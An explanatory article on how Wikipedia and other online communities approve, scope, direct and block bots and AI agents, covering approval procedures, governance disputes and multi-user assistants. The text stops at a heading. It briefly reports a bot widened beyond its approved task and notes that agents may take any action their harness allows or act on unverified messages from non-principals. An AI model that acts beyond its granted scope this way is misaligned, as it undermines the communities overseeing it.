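# Governing bots and AI agents that act for groups in shared online spaces

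## What is a group's bot, and why did communities start to regulate bots?

A bot is a program that acts through an account in an online space without a person deciding each action. Since the early 2000s, bots have edited encyclopedias, removed spam from forums and proposed changes to software. Many work in shared spaces, meaning wikis, channels, forums or code repositories that many people use and no single user controls. People in such a space may want different things from the same bot. Someone needs the authority to let it in, and someone must be able to stop it when it goes wrong. English Wikipedia, whose volunteers have had a bot policy since the early 2000s, is the best-documented case of a group working out these problems.

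### One bot and the people around it

AnomieBOT is a Wikipedia bot that does many small clerical jobs. Geiger (2017), in *Beyond opening up the black box*, explains one of them through the composite case of a professor who dislikes some wording in the Wikipedia article about them. Editors prefer that people with a conflict of interest ask before changing anything, so the professor should propose the change on the article's talk page, where editors discuss the article, and put a short tag at the top. AnomieBOT scans new talk-page messages for that tag. Within minutes it adds a summary of the request to a central queue, with the date and a note on whether the article is locked against public editing. The queue held 87 requests on 19 May 2015. A volunteer looking for something to do reads the request and makes the change, tells the professor to make it, or explains what is wrong with it. The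 volunteer then leaves a different tag, and the bot moves the request to an archive. The bot's code matches a pattern of text and doesn't judge whether a request has merit.

A bot's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does. A directing user is someone other than the operator who tells the bot to carry out a particular action, as the professor does by placing the tag. The community consists of the volunteers who use the space, set up the queue and let a bot maintain it.

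A bystander is a person whom a bot affects but who neither runs it nor asked for it. AnomieBOT's queue has few obvious bystanders, but ClueBot NG, which removes vandalism from Wikipedia, affects them constantly. It scores every new edit on its likeness to known vandalism and removes the edit if the score passes a threshold. reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and the public good, describes how ClueBot NG deleted a true statement by a new user, Ariana, that the actor Ellie Kemper was voicing a role in a children's television series. Some bots let bystanders opt out, so that the bot leaves a person or page alone, but this is little use to a newcomer who has never heard of the bot.

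An assistant that serves one user has a simpler position because it has only one principal, meaning someone on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom it is accountable. That user can read a draft and discard it before anyone else sees it. AnomieBOT's operator, the professor and the volunteers who work through the queue all have some claim on the bot, and their claims can conflict. For example, if the professor could tell it to move one request to the head of the queue, 86 other people would wait longer.

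### How Wikipedia's editors keep order

An editor is anyone who changes a page, and editing most pages does not require an account. *HelloFresh* (2024), a paper that tests language models on Wikipedia edits, explains that a change goes live at once. Other volunteers then check recent changes for errors and vandalism, and any user can revert (undo) an edit. Review mostly comes after publication, so it depends on people being able to see what has changed.

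Editors take disagreements to talk pages and try to reach consensus, which depends on open discussion and the strength of the arguments, not on votes alone. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these article discussions from the project pages where editors keep policies and hold wider consultations. The bot rules are on a project page, and editors can change them through the same kind of discussion.

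Some powers belong to administrators, trusted editors who can delete pages, protect them from changes and block accounts from editing. In May 2026 English Wikipedia had 810 administrators and about 276,000 active editors, according to Wikipedia's statistics page, or roughly one administrator for every 340 editors.

A bot works through its own account, and its operator remains responsible for everything the account does. Before the bot starts a task, the operator files a public request for approval for that task. The Bot Approvals Group, a volunteer committee, approves or refuses it. Approval covers only a stated set of actions, called the bot's scope.

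### From bulk imports to a bot policy

None of this existed when automated editing began. In 2001 and 2002 contributors imported several hundred entries from Easton's Bible Dictionary, which was then about a century old. Wikipedia's history of Wikipedia bots records complaints that the entries were biased, out of date and full of pedantic Victorian prose. Because the import was small and editors had only one person to contact, they could handle the complaints by writing to the bot's creator on a mailing list and on talk pages. They also revised the guidelines for new contributors.

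Between 18 and 26 October 2002, a Wikipedia editor called Ram-Man used a program called rambot to create about 30,000 articles on American cities from census tables, at a rate of thousands a day. An error in the data corrupted about 2,000 of them. The bot also made the list of recent changes hard to use for a time, so people who wanted to check other editors' work could no longer find it easily. The discussion that followed led editors to write a bot policy. The first rules were therefore a response to the disruption of this checking at least as much as to the bad articles.

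According to Dalgali and Crowston's *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots*, a committee called the Bot Approvals Group followed in 2004. Its members include both bot developers and other editors.

Wikipedia communities made different choices about letting bots create articles in bulk. By 2013 Lsjbot, a program by the linguist Sverker Johansson, had written about 454,000 articles on Swedish Wikipedia, around half of that edition. It later wrote much of the edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, which now has 6.1 million articles and is second in size only to English. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) note in *Wikipedia at 25*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, that the Cebuano edition has relatively few active users. English Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, now require approval for any large-scale page creation. They never set a number for "large-scale", but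 nobody opposed a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50".

Meanwhile, bots were taking on work that affected people more directly than census tables did. Geiger's chapter in *Critical Point of View* (2011), a collection of essays on Wikipedia, describes 3RRBot, which looked for editors who had reversed other people's work on an article more than three times in 24 hours and reported them to administrators. Bots made about half of all edits to the page where editors report vandals. Dalgali and Crowston cite an analysis by Clément and Guitton of 6,528 comments on the talk pages of 50 bots. Users liked "servant" bots, which do laborious chores under users' control, but reacted to "policing" bots, which enforce norms, mostly with either praise or hostility.

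During the 2010s bots also became familiar on Reddit, Twitch, Discord and Slack, where communities often use bots they did not write. The volunteers who run a Discord server or a Twitch channel commonly install a third-party bot, a ready-made program from outside developers, and adjust its settings. The operator may then be a company with no other connection to the group, which makes it harder to settle a complaint the way editors settled the one about Easton's dictionary.

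### How much of the editing bots do

Studies from 2005 and 2006 found that bots made only 3 to 5 per cent of Wikipedia edits, so early researchers could reasonably treat them as a minor matter. *The Social Roles of Bots and Assisted Editing Programs* (Geiger, 2009) examined every edit between 4 February and 1 April 2009, about 12.35 million, and found that bots had made 16.33 per cent of them. People using assisted-editing programs, which speed up the work but leave each decision to a person, made another 12 per cent.

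On English Wikipedia, the share has stayed near that level. According to Geiger's later work, bots made about 20 per cent of edits to articles in July 2017, when 22 of the 25 most active accounts were bots. For 2025, Wikipedia's statistics page lists 11 million bot edits out of 62 million, or about 18 per cent.

Much higher published figures usually measure something else. Bots made about 27 per cent of edits across all language editions of Wikipedia in 2025. Their share was about 39 per cent across all projects of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, because that total includes the image library Commons and the database Wikidata. Seets and colleagues report that bots made nearly 40 per cent of Wikipedia's edits in 2024, which looks more like the figure for all projects than the one for Wikipedia.

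### Three reasons for special rules

As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy required bots to meet high standards before operating because they can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny than a person's, and they may cause severe disruption if they malfunction or someone misuses them.

Speed is a problem because bots can edit faster than people can check the edits. By custom, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute unless it has explicit approval for more. Even at that rate, a bot running for a full day would make 28,800 edits, nearly as many as the articles rambot created in its whole run.

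The low level of scrutiny is partly the community's own choice. Once an account has the "bot" flag, the software hides its edits from the default view of recent changes. This keeps the list readable, which was the problem in 2002, but it also means that few people look at what the bot does. XMS Wiki's *Bots* page defends the same arrangement by saying that "the nature of their edits is well defined" and that a bot that strays from its task will quickly be blocked. Guild Wars Wiki, a wiki for players of the game Guild Wars, also hides bot edits, but its *Bots* policy requires anyone who uses a bot account to give every user a way to pause it within five edits.

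Bot edits on Wikipedia have also gone unchecked for years. In 2008, ClueBot II used a NASA database to create about 15,000 tiny articles on asteroids. Other bots then made small changes to tags and style. Editors didn't undo the work and fold it into a list until 2012, according to a press account quoted in Wikipedia's history of Wikipedia bots.

Bots can be disruptive because a script repeats its mistake on every page where the same conditions hold, which is how one faulty data set spoiled 2,000 articles. The policy requires operators to repair such damage and keeps unsupervised bots away from most work where errors are hard to foresee. For example, unsupervised bots generally may not correct spelling, because a word that is wrong in one sentence may be right in a quotation or a name.

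### Where AI agents fit badly

An AI agent is a bot that uses a large language model to choose its own steps towards a goal stated in ordinary language. It meets the policy's definition of a bot because nobody needs to decide each edit after launch. The reasoning behind the rules fits AI agents less well. In *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) note that most early bots were scripts and that bots exist to automate repetitive or large-scale tasks. They found different patterns in how editors use language models.

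An agent that rewrites three paragraphs an hour is slower than many human editors, so a speed limit would not restrict it. If its operator never asked for a bot flag, its edits appear in recent changes beside everyone else's, and volunteers give them the same quick look. They learn little from it. Someone who had read ten of rambot's city articles had a fair idea of the other 30,000, because all came from one template. Ten good edits by an agent are weaker evidence about the eleventh, which may concern another subject and cite a source that does not support it. XMS Wiki's argument for light scrutiny depends on edits being well defined, and those of an agent with an open-ended goal are not. An agent can also do harm without malfunctioning, by writing plausible sentences that are false. Editors cannot find all of these by searching for a common pattern, as they could with a script's mistakes.

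When an operator runs an agent quickly, or runs hundreds at once, the older concerns about speed and disruption matter as much as they did in 2002. But a community that watched only for fast, repetitive editing would miss an agent that edits slowly.

Fluency also makes it harder to tell who is talking. In November 2006, an account called AntiVandalBot stood for election to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which rules on disputes that editors cannot settle in other ways. Its candidate statement read, "I have no intelligence, I am only lines of code." The bot's operator, an administrator known as Tawker, denied acting through it, but irritated editors blamed Tawker anyway. They could be confident that Tawker was responsible because a program that reverted vandalism could not write a campaign statement. An AI agent can write one and answer objections to it. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators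 should not use a bot account to respond to messages about the bot, so that a complaint reaches a person who replies under their own name. When an agent replies for itself, the editor who complained may not know whether its operator has seen the complaint.

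## How does a community give a bot permission to act?

English Wikipedia's editors give a bot permission for one task at a time. An operator who wants a bot to repair broken links and archive old discussions will usually need two approvals, even if one account does both jobs. Wikipedia's bot policy quotes an editor, Headbomb, who compares an approval to a driving licence. People who drive without one can get into trouble however well they drive, and people who have one still may not speed. An approval is narrower than a driving licence, though, because it covers only the job in the bot's application.

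This is the procedure as it stood in May 2024. Its basic rule still applied in October 2026: Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and community editors approve them, according to *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026), a news report on unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents.

### From application to approval

The operator starts by creating a separate account for the bot. The account's name should show that it is a bot, usually by ending in "Bot", and its user page must prominently identify the operator's own account. People who edit without an account have to register before they can run a bot. A bot may edit only while logged in, and new bots must use a software check that stops them if the login fails. Otherwise, edits made while logged out would not appear under the bot's name, and a volunteer reading a page's history would have trouble finding whom to contact.

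The applicant next submits a request for approval, which describes precisely what the bot will do, whether a person assists it, how often it will run and at what rate. The request also links to discussions in which editors agreed they wanted the task done. The applicant should be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of work. Publishing the bot's code is optional. A request can be refused at once if its description is vague. The application for DiyarBot said only that it would make repetitive edits "that would be extremely tedious to do manually", which is true of most bots. Dalgali and Crowston report that a committee member refused it and advised the applicant to edit by hand for a while before returning with something more specific.

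The operator has to show that the bot is harmless and useful, and that it does not consume resources unnecessarily. The operator must also show that the bot performs only tasks for which there is consensus, carefully follows Wikipedia's policies and guidelines, and leaves informative messages and edit summaries, the short notes that accompany each change in a page's history.

Reviewers can judge an edit summary by reading it and use a test run to see whether the code works on the pages it runs on, but consensus has to come from the people who edit the affected pages. According to the bot policy, agreement among a few editors on a quiet talk page has frequently led to controversy once the wider community noticed. Reviewers therefore often ask operators to announce their plans on the noticeboards of the areas that the bot would affect.

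Anyone may comment on the request. A member of the Bot Approvals Group will typically authorise a short trial and set its terms. The bot runs slowly enough for people to check its edits, while the operator supervises, reviews the results and repairs any mistakes. If problems appear, the group can order a longer trial. In the trial of the bot task DannyS712 bot 33, the operator made the first few edits by hand to get the search pattern right, previewed the rest, and reported 52 edits with no errors seen.

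An error-free trial of 52 pages rules out a badly broken bot but not a mediocre one. If those pages were a random sample of the pages awaiting the bot, a program that made mistakes on 5.6 per cent of pages would still pass without an error about one time in twenty. It would then make mistakes on about 560 of every 10,000 pages. The trial is even weaker evidence if the remaining pages contain unusual formatting that was absent from the sample.

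After the trial, a committee member approves or declines the request. The operator can also withdraw it, and the committee can mark an abandoned request as expired. Members may skip the trial for a simple, uncontroversial task or a copy of an existing one, especially when they trust the operator. The committee may also reject a controversial or commonly declined proposal straight away. Editors keep closed requests in a public archive, so someone with a complaint years later can compare what a bot is doing with what its operator said it would do.

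An operator does not need to apply for permission to make a few test edits on practice pages, or to run a program that affects only the operator's own user pages and causes no other disruption.

### Who can approve, flag and block

Once the committee approves a bot, it asks a bureaucrat to add the bot flag to the bot's account. A bureaucrat is an editor whom the community trusts to grant certain rights to other accounts. The flag makes the bot's edits less visible and removes some of the software's technical limits, which approval alone does not do. Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or does something its approval doesn't cover. Approving, flagging and blocking belong to separate roles, although one person may hold more than one.

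The committee also decides whether borderline cases count as bots or as assisted editing, in which a person makes each decision. Assisted editing does not generally need bot approval, but the makers of a tool for it may set up their own system for admitting users. The makers of AutoWikiBrowser, a program for making many similar edits, have done this. Other editors may still treat people as bots if they edit very fast with such tools.

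The bot policy gives the committee no authority over how operators behave. Editors take complaints about an operator to Wikipedia's ordinary dispute resolution process, and appeals about a bot to a public noticeboard. An appeal can result in a new approval, revocation of an existing one or extra conditions.

The committee does not control the general rules either. On 8 May 2011 an editor called Jc3s5h complained about Yobot, which was replacing the codes for Greek letters with the letters themselves. This does no harm in a passage of Greek, but an isolated capital alpha looks just like a Latin A, and the next editor may not notice the difference. Jc3s5h wanted bot owners to agree that only people should make such changes. *Bot policy/Archive 25*, from Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, records that after a week without a reply, Jc3s5h took the silence as a refusal by the committee to decide,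 moved the question to the talk page for Wikipedia's style manual, and planned to amend the bot policy if a consensus formed there. Under the current policy, replacing codes with hard-to-identify characters normally requires human attention.

### What an approval covers

Operators may fix faults and make small improvements without going back to the committee, as long as the changes stay within a reasonable interpretation of the original request and have consensus. For example, if a bot is approved to archive old discussions for one WikiProject (a group of editors who work on a shared subject), its operator may change how old a discussion must be before the bot archives it. Archiving another project's discussions would probably need a new request, though perhaps a quick one. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles would need further approval to remove deleted files.

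A developer on the German Wikipedia expanded a bot beyond its approved task and caused a controversy that editors had to resolve, according to research by Müller-Birn and colleagues cited in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017). Müller-Birn and colleagues also warned that rules become "harder to change and easier to enforce" once developers build them into bots or the site's software. An operator who quietly widens a bot's task can therefore put a new rule into practice before other editors can object.

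Approvals have no end date. They lapse only if neither the bot nor its listed operator has done anything on the site for two years. Someone then posts a notice on the bots' noticeboard and the operator's talk page, and a week later the approvals expire and the bot loses its flag. An operator who comes back has to file a new request. An idle bot therefore keeps its approval while its operator is still editing, and a running bot keeps its approval after its operator has stopped. The rule removes approvals from abandoned bots, but it does not prompt anyone to check whether editors still want a task they agreed to ten years ago. An editor who doubts that the task is still wanted has to ask for a re-examination.

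Some Wikipedia editors at first resisted even the modest limit of removing approval from inactive bots. In May 2008 an editor called Franamax suggested that operators should declare how often their bots would run, and that a bot meant to run monthly should lose its approval after two years without activity. *Bot policy/Archive 22*, from Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, records two replies. One editor said that earlier discussions had opposed removing a bot's status unless someone had abused it or the owner agreed. Another doubted that people would support blocking a helpful bot because its operator hadn't filled in the right forms. The rule that editors eventually adopted avoids the second problem because it applies only to bots that have stopped working.

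Some tasks are nearly impossible to get approved. Unsupervised bots generally may not make context-sensitive changes, which normally require a person's attention. Examples include correcting spelling, converting British English to American English, and tagging a phrase as evasive. The bot policy allows two exceptions, both of which also require consensus. One applies when the operator can show that no false positives will occur, for example by listing every change before a single run. The other applies when the community accepts a known rate of mistakes, as it has for bots that remove vandalism.

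Most of what an AI agent would do to an article's prose falls under this restriction. The operator could give reviewers a complete list of changes in advance only if the agent drafted them all first. A person could then check the drafts, and the agent would no longer be unsupervised. That leaves the exception for an accepted rate of mistakes. Editors can estimate this rate for an anti-vandalism bot by checking a sample of the edits it removed. For an agent that writes sentences and cites sources, they would also have to read the sources.

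Bots should not assign people to categories, and a person should check the list of affected articles before a bot adds any sensitive category. A bot needs separate consensus to make changes to a page's underlying code that readers would never notice, because these changes fill the lists that volunteers use to watch for bad edits. It may sometimes make them alongside a more substantial change.

Bots with administrator powers, which can for example delete pages or block accounts, go through the strictest approval process. The operator must already be an administrator and, before filing a request, must show in a well-attended forum that the community wants the bot. The code may stay private, but any committee member or administrator can demand to inspect it. The operator should test the bot without administrator rights where practical, or run it from their own account with its edits clearly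 marked. Finally, a bureaucrat checks that the discussion had enough publicity and support.

Operators must monitor such bots closely, including after every code update, and shut them down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour. An administrator who loses that status also loses it for any bots they run, unless they resigned uncontroversially. Otherwise, someone the community removed for abusing the power to block people could keep blocking them through a bot.

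### Addbot's 32nd task

The largest documented use of these approvals arose from redundant links between Wikipedia's language editions. For years, each article contained a hidden list of links to articles on the same subject in other languages, so that "Japan" in English led to "Japon" in French. People maintained the lists at first, and later dozens of bots did. Then Wikidata, a central database, let editors store each set of links once, so the old list served no purpose on any page whose links had moved there.

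On 14 February 2013 Adam Shoreland, an employee of the German organisation Wikimedia Deutschland, asked permission for Addbot to remove links from English articles. The bot would look up each article in Wikidata and delete from the article only the links that Wikidata also stored. It was Shoreland's 32nd task request for the Addbot account. The Bot Approvals Group discussed the request and approved a full run within two days.

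Shoreland also needed permission from many other language editions, whose own approval groups considered the task separately, and obtained a global approval for editions too small to have such a group. A central page listed the approvals and when and where the bot would operate. Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots from English Wikipedia. Geiger and Halfaker found that the task finished as planned with no major objections, although a count of reverts alone would make it look like the worst conflict between bots on record.

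Those removals averaged about five a minute over the 20 days, well below the customary maximum of twenty, although the count leaves out any edits in which Addbot removed links that people had added. A more important safeguard than speed was that the bot left a link in the article if Wikidata did not have it, so a gap in the database would not destroy information. Editors had already agreed to move the links, which was the harder part, and reviewers had only to decide whether this program would move them correctly.

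Two days was enough for a request like that from an operator the committee knew well, but it is not always enough. In December 2006, the committee took less than two days to approve HagermanBot, which signs comments that people leave unsigned, and users soon complained about things that nobody had raised in the discussion.

### What reviewers pay attention to

Addbot's request went unusually smoothly, so it is weak evidence of how the committee handles ordinary ones. Dalgali and Crowston studied 100 requests, which they collected between 16 March and 29 May 2019. They recorded how long each discussion lasted, whether the bot was automatic, supervised or manual, how often it would run each month and how many pages it would affect. They then looked for common words and phrases in the discussions and tested which features were associated with approval.

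Manual operation was the only significant predictor of the decision in a model that also included the number of pages, the number of runs and the length of the discussion. It reduced the odds of approval (the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal) by a factor of about 12. Dalgali and Crowston conclude that the committee tends to prefer automatic and supervised bots. Another possible explanation is that many manual proposals did not need to be bots. If a person starts the program and checks each edit, an assisted-editing tool may be enough. Dalgali and Crowston make a similar suggestion about AutoWikiBrowser, which came up more often in the discussions of refused requests.

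Neither the number of pages nor the number of runs was significantly related to approval. This is slightly surprising, given that the community regulates bots partly because they can do so much so quickly. Reviewers may care only whether an edit is correct, whether it affects 50 pages or 50,000. But a sample of 100 could easily miss a moderate effect, so the result is weak evidence that scale makes no difference.

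The kind of task did not predict the outcome either. One operator applied to run PkbwcgsBot 13, which would fix the formatting of ordinal numbers, and PkbwcgsBot 21, which would repair unmatched square brackets. Both would use AutoWikiBrowser to correct small errors in code. The committee approved the first and refused the second, because a member thought that fixing brackets depended too much on context for a program to do it blindly. The requests were similar in subject but quite different under the rule on context-sensitive changes.

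Reviewers also asked whether a bot was needed. PkbwcgsBot 10 would have fixed double redirects, which occur when a page sends readers to a second page that sends them to a third. A committee member pointed out that several more robust bots already did this and waited before acting in case someone was still working on the page. Another member agreed there was no clear reason for the task. The first member refused the request about three and a half hours after raising the objection.

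Quick refusals like this one probably help explain why discussions of failed requests in the study lasted about 12 days on average, compared with about 21 days for approved ones. Dalgali and Crowston interpret the difference as a sign that the committee takes time to pick the most valuable bots. A simpler explanation is that an approved bot usually has to go through a trial, whereas a member can reject a hopeless proposal the same day.

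The most worrying finding is about harmlessness, the policy's first requirement. Dalgali and Crowston found no expressions related to it among the most common words and phrases in the discussions. This is better evidence that reviewers seldom discuss harm in general terms than that they ignore it, because word counts are a poor way to detect concern about harm. The reviewer who refused the bracket-fixing bot was worried that it would damage articles but wrote about "context", and others might mention false positives or broken pages. Dalgali and Crowston recommend that operators list a bot's possible harms, with solutions, and that reviewers discuss these before the trial. That seems sensible, and it might have helped with HagermanBot.

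Some of the other statistics also need caution. A group of words that the researchers named "approved updates" was associated with odds of approval about 13 million times higher. Reviewers write "approved" when they approve something, so this result probably reflects the decision more than anything that led to it. The sample also contains several requests by the same operator. The committee's opinion of that person may have influenced all of them, which would leave fewer than 100 independent decisions.

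### Who approved the committee?

The members who make these decisions have not always had a secure mandate. *BAG, CU nominations*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost, dates the Bot Approvals Group to March 2006, when it had seven members. Geiger and Halfaker write that the group has existed "in some form" since 2004. The dates may differ because the two sources define the group differently. One participant in the arguments of 2008 recalled that bots had needed approval before the group existed, and that a single editor had given it until shortly before the group formed.

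By April 2008 the committee had 28 members, half of them active. Most had joined through nominations on the committee's talk page, which few outsiders read. Some editors objected that a small circle was choosing its own members and then deciding which programs could edit an encyclopedia that belonged to everyone. In May 2007 the editor Durin had proposed deleting the committee's page, arguing that the group had created "a rather massive bureaucracy for itself". The editor who closed the discussion kept the page but suggested that some reform might be needed.

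The committee then tried open membership. Anyone could join who had experience running or writing bots, could program, and understood the bot policy and the committee's role. Open membership ended in February 2008, after a member who had joined by self-nomination speedily approved a bot that did not follow the policy. A single member can approve a bot without a trial, so the committee had no reliable way to catch a newcomer's mistake before the bot started editing. Still, one bad decision is not much evidence about open membership in general.

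On 19 April 2008, as an experiment, members began seeking nomination or reconfirmation on the much busier page where editors choose administrators. Four sitting members were soon reconfirmed, but in an informal poll nearly 90 per cent of commenters opposed putting the nominations there.

On 9 May an editor called Monobi proposed abolishing the committee. Monobi argued that the community had never ratified it and that its members changed the admission process whenever their control was threatened. Under the proposal, everyone would decide together whether a bot was useful, and people with technical knowledge would simply comment on the code. Locke Cole, another editor, supported a version in which a bureaucrat would judge the result of each discussion.

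The weak point of this plan was that it relied on enough people taking part. On the bot policy talk page, one editor replied that a discussion posted on the administrators' noticeboard had attracted no responses. If few people turn up to discuss a task such as repairing square brackets, the community's decision will in practice be made by the same handful of bot enthusiasts, and no one will have checked whether they know the rules. Another editor, Gimmetrow, defended the committee on different grounds, saying that it had taken over an existing approval requirement, so its creation had not imposed anything new on operators.

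Low participation was also a problem in choosing members. The editor Happy-melon argued that five or six people could not represent a consensus, even if they all agreed, so a bureaucrat should close every nomination. A bureaucrat had just closed six nominations in under half an hour, approving five. Others thought a bureaucrat was unnecessary when the result was obvious.

Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group survived, and its current rules resemble Happy-melon's proposal. Candidates still apply on its talk page, but they must announce the application on the administrators' noticeboard, a general discussion page, the bots' noticeboard and the bot policy's talk page. After seven days, a bureaucrat who took no part in the discussion closes it. Members who do nothing related to bots for two years must leave, though they can apply again. These changes address the charge that members appoint one another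 in private, but they can't guarantee that anyone outside the group will take an interest.

### Permission without a standing committee

Dozens of other language editions have bot policies and approval processes, generally modelled on the English one, according to Geiger and Halfaker. The smaller editions share a stricter global process, in which operators apply to the stewards, volunteers who hold powers across all of Wikimedia's wikis. Requests for global status stay open for at least two weeks, according to Wikimedia's *Steward requests/Bot status*, whereas the English committee took two days to decide on Addbot. The longer wait makes sense because a bot with global status may edit wikis where hardly anyone is around to notice a mistake.

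Under the code of conduct for automated edits on OpenStreetMap, a world map edited by volunteers, people who plan to change map data in bulk should document the plan and discuss it with the affected community first. Other mappers can reverse edits made without that discussion. OpenStreetMap has no equivalent of the Bot Approvals Group, which avoids the problem of who appoints the committee but can leave operators unsure when they have permission. If nobody replies to a proposal, mappers may have no objection, or they may not have seen it. On English Wikipedia, an operator who gets no reply has to wait until a committee member approves the request.

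On Discord, a server's owner, or anyone the owner has allowed to manage the server, can install a bot for the whole server in a few clicks. The installation screen lists the permissions the bot requests, such as reading messages or removing members. On Reddit, a community's moderators can make a bot's account a moderator and choose its powers. Neither platform requires a public proposal or a trial. This is convenient for a small group of friends, who can complain to the owner directly, but in a server with 50,000 members, most people may first learn about a bot when it deletes something they wrote.

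Libera.Chat, a network of text channels popular with open-source software projects, combines local permission with rules for the whole network. A bot may not join a channel unless the people who run that channel agree. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) adds a rule that staff assume a language model may spuriously take any action allowed by its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Staff may also ban a program altogether if people tend to misconfigure it in ways that break these rules.

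Under Libera.Chat's assumption about harnesses, the people who run a channel may be agreeing to more than the task an operator describes. A Wikipedia approval describes a task, and reviewers can expect a script to keep to it because the code contains instructions for little else. An operator might also describe an AI agent by its task, such as answering questions about software. But if its harness lets it send private messages or join other channels, Libera.Chat's rule requires the people who run the channel to treat those actions as possible too, whatever the operator intends. In July 2026 people were still connecting agents built with the programs OpenClaw and Hermes, and several wrote to the network's staff as if they thought their software was exempt from the rules.

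## Whose instructions should the bot follow?

English Wikipedia puts the community first. Editors decide by consensus which tasks they want done, and the operator runs the bot within the scope approved by the Bot Approvals Group. Some operators also let other editors, called directing users, give a bot instructions, such as telling an archiving bot which discussion to archive next. Wikipedia's bot policy allows this on three conditions: the directing user's identity must be public, the bot must have a reliable way to verify it, and the user must know enough to stay within consensus. A directing user still cannot take the bot outside its approved scope.

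### What each condition prevents

Edit summaries usually disclose who directed the bot by linking to that user's name. Without this disclosure, the page history would show only the bot's name, and anyone who objected would complain to an operator who might know nothing about the edit. People could also use the bot to make changes they did not want connected to their own accounts.

Verification stops one person from giving the bot orders in another's name. The method must be "not easily faked, bypassed or avoided", such as a wiki login or a password that is hard to guess, and sensitive actions may need a stronger method. Disclosing who gave an order without verifying their identity could be worse than doing neither, because the edit summary might publicly attribute the edit to someone who had nothing to do with it.

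The competence condition deals with honest people who give bad orders. A new editor might log in under their own name and tell a bot to rename 200 articles in a style that editors rejected last year. Disclosure and verification would help others find that editor afterwards, but the articles would already have the wrong names. Competence is the hardest condition to check. Software can check a password, but the policy includes no test for whether someone understands consensus, so in practice operators have to decide whom to trust.

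Where possible, the policy prefers a simpler arrangement based on OAuth, a standard that lets a program act through a person's account without learning the password. The edit then appears under the directing user's name. The bot's account makes more sense when an action requires powers the directing user lacks. The three conditions matter most in these cases, because the user is acting with the bot's powers.

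The policy's conditions determine who may instruct a bot, but not whose instructions prevail when they conflict. Two experienced editors, both logged in, could tell the same bot to do opposite things. The policy does not rank them, so they would have to resolve it on a talk page like any other disagreement. Editors do not always notice a contradiction in time. For example, RussBot and Cydebot were both approved but had inconsistent instructions.

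### Assistants built for one user

Most AI assistants instead organise information and authority around one primary user. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this the "single-user assumption" in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a review of 58 studies of what happens when such assistants begin to involve more people. One risk they describe is that an assistant treats a third person's words as the primary user's own input. In a group, this would defeat the purpose of Wikipedia's verification condition.

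The assumption comes partly from how developers train the models. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that standard training data labels every human message "user". The systems they tested had no separate label for each person, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages, with names attached, into a single user turn. A model can read the names, but the format doesn't show what authority each person has. Later training usually reduces people's preferences to one score. This teaches a model what an average user would like, which is little help when two users want different things.

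AI companies do rank instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains a "chain of command" for reconciling instructions from OpenAI, from the developer who builds a product on the model, and from the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level and that the model should "prioritize the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions when conflicts arise". This ranking settles a conflict between a developer and a user, but on its own it can't settle one between two club members who are both users.

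Anthropic's comparable document for its model Claude is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The company calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. A group that uses either company's model therefore starts with rules its members did not write, but it still needs its own rules about which member may decide what.

### Who can call the agent, and whose messages it reads

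Some of those rules can go into the software that connects a model to a chat. OpenClaw, one program people used to connect agents to Libera.Chat, has settings for who may trigger an agent and separate settings for what the model reads. The *Groups* page of its documentation describes how these settings worked in May 2026.

By default, an OpenClaw agent responds only in groups or to senders on an approved list, and only when someone mentions it. If a message in an approved group doesn't mention the agent, the software can store it as context, which the model may read when a later message triggers a response. The model also generally receives quoted text and earlier messages in a thread, even if their authors can't trigger a response. Some chat services already filter this material by sender, and OpenClaw's developers planned to make such filtering more consistent.

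People can influence an agent without being able to give it orders. Suppose a club's agent obeys only the treasurer, and a guest writes in the group chat that the next meeting has moved to Friday. When the treasurer asks the agent to book a room for the next meeting, it may read the guest's message and book the room for Friday.

Hiding the guest's messages from the model would prevent this, but if the meeting really had moved, the agent would book the wrong day. Yang and colleagues tested a filter of this kind, which showed the model requests only from the people with the most authority. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, by 15.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points for Qwen3-30B, although that drop could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that filtering simplifies the choice between requests but can remove context that the model needs. It would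 be better for the agent to read messages from many people, take instructions from only a few, and check a claim with someone who would know before acting on it.

OpenClaw can also give members different powers. For instance, a group's settings can forbid the agent to run commands on the host computer, with an exception for one named sender. The software enforces this limit, so it does not depend on the model's judgement of who sounds trustworthy.

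An agent that also talks to group members privately could bring what they say into the group. *Working with Agentic ‘Teammates’* (2026) describes Team Agent, a workplace agent that takes part in group chats, shared documents and code repositories through its own account. An administrator chose which folders and documents it could open by default, and team members could then adjust its access to files. The system kept one-to-one conversations out of what the model read in group chats. OpenClaw's basic set-up keeps separate sessions for private and group chats but shares the agent's memory and workspace between them. Its documentation recommends a second agent for anyone who needs to keep private and group information completely separate.

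Members of a group may also want to know who told the agent to speak. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reports on Liv, a personal agent that one of the researchers brought into a group chat. When Liv replied, the others could not tell whether the researcher had asked for that reply, left a standing instruction, or given no instruction. When Liv chose a venue, they did not know whether the choice reflected the researcher's preference. Wikipedia's disclosure condition would have helped. A short note naming the person who requested each message would let the others know whom to ask.

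### What agents do when people disagree

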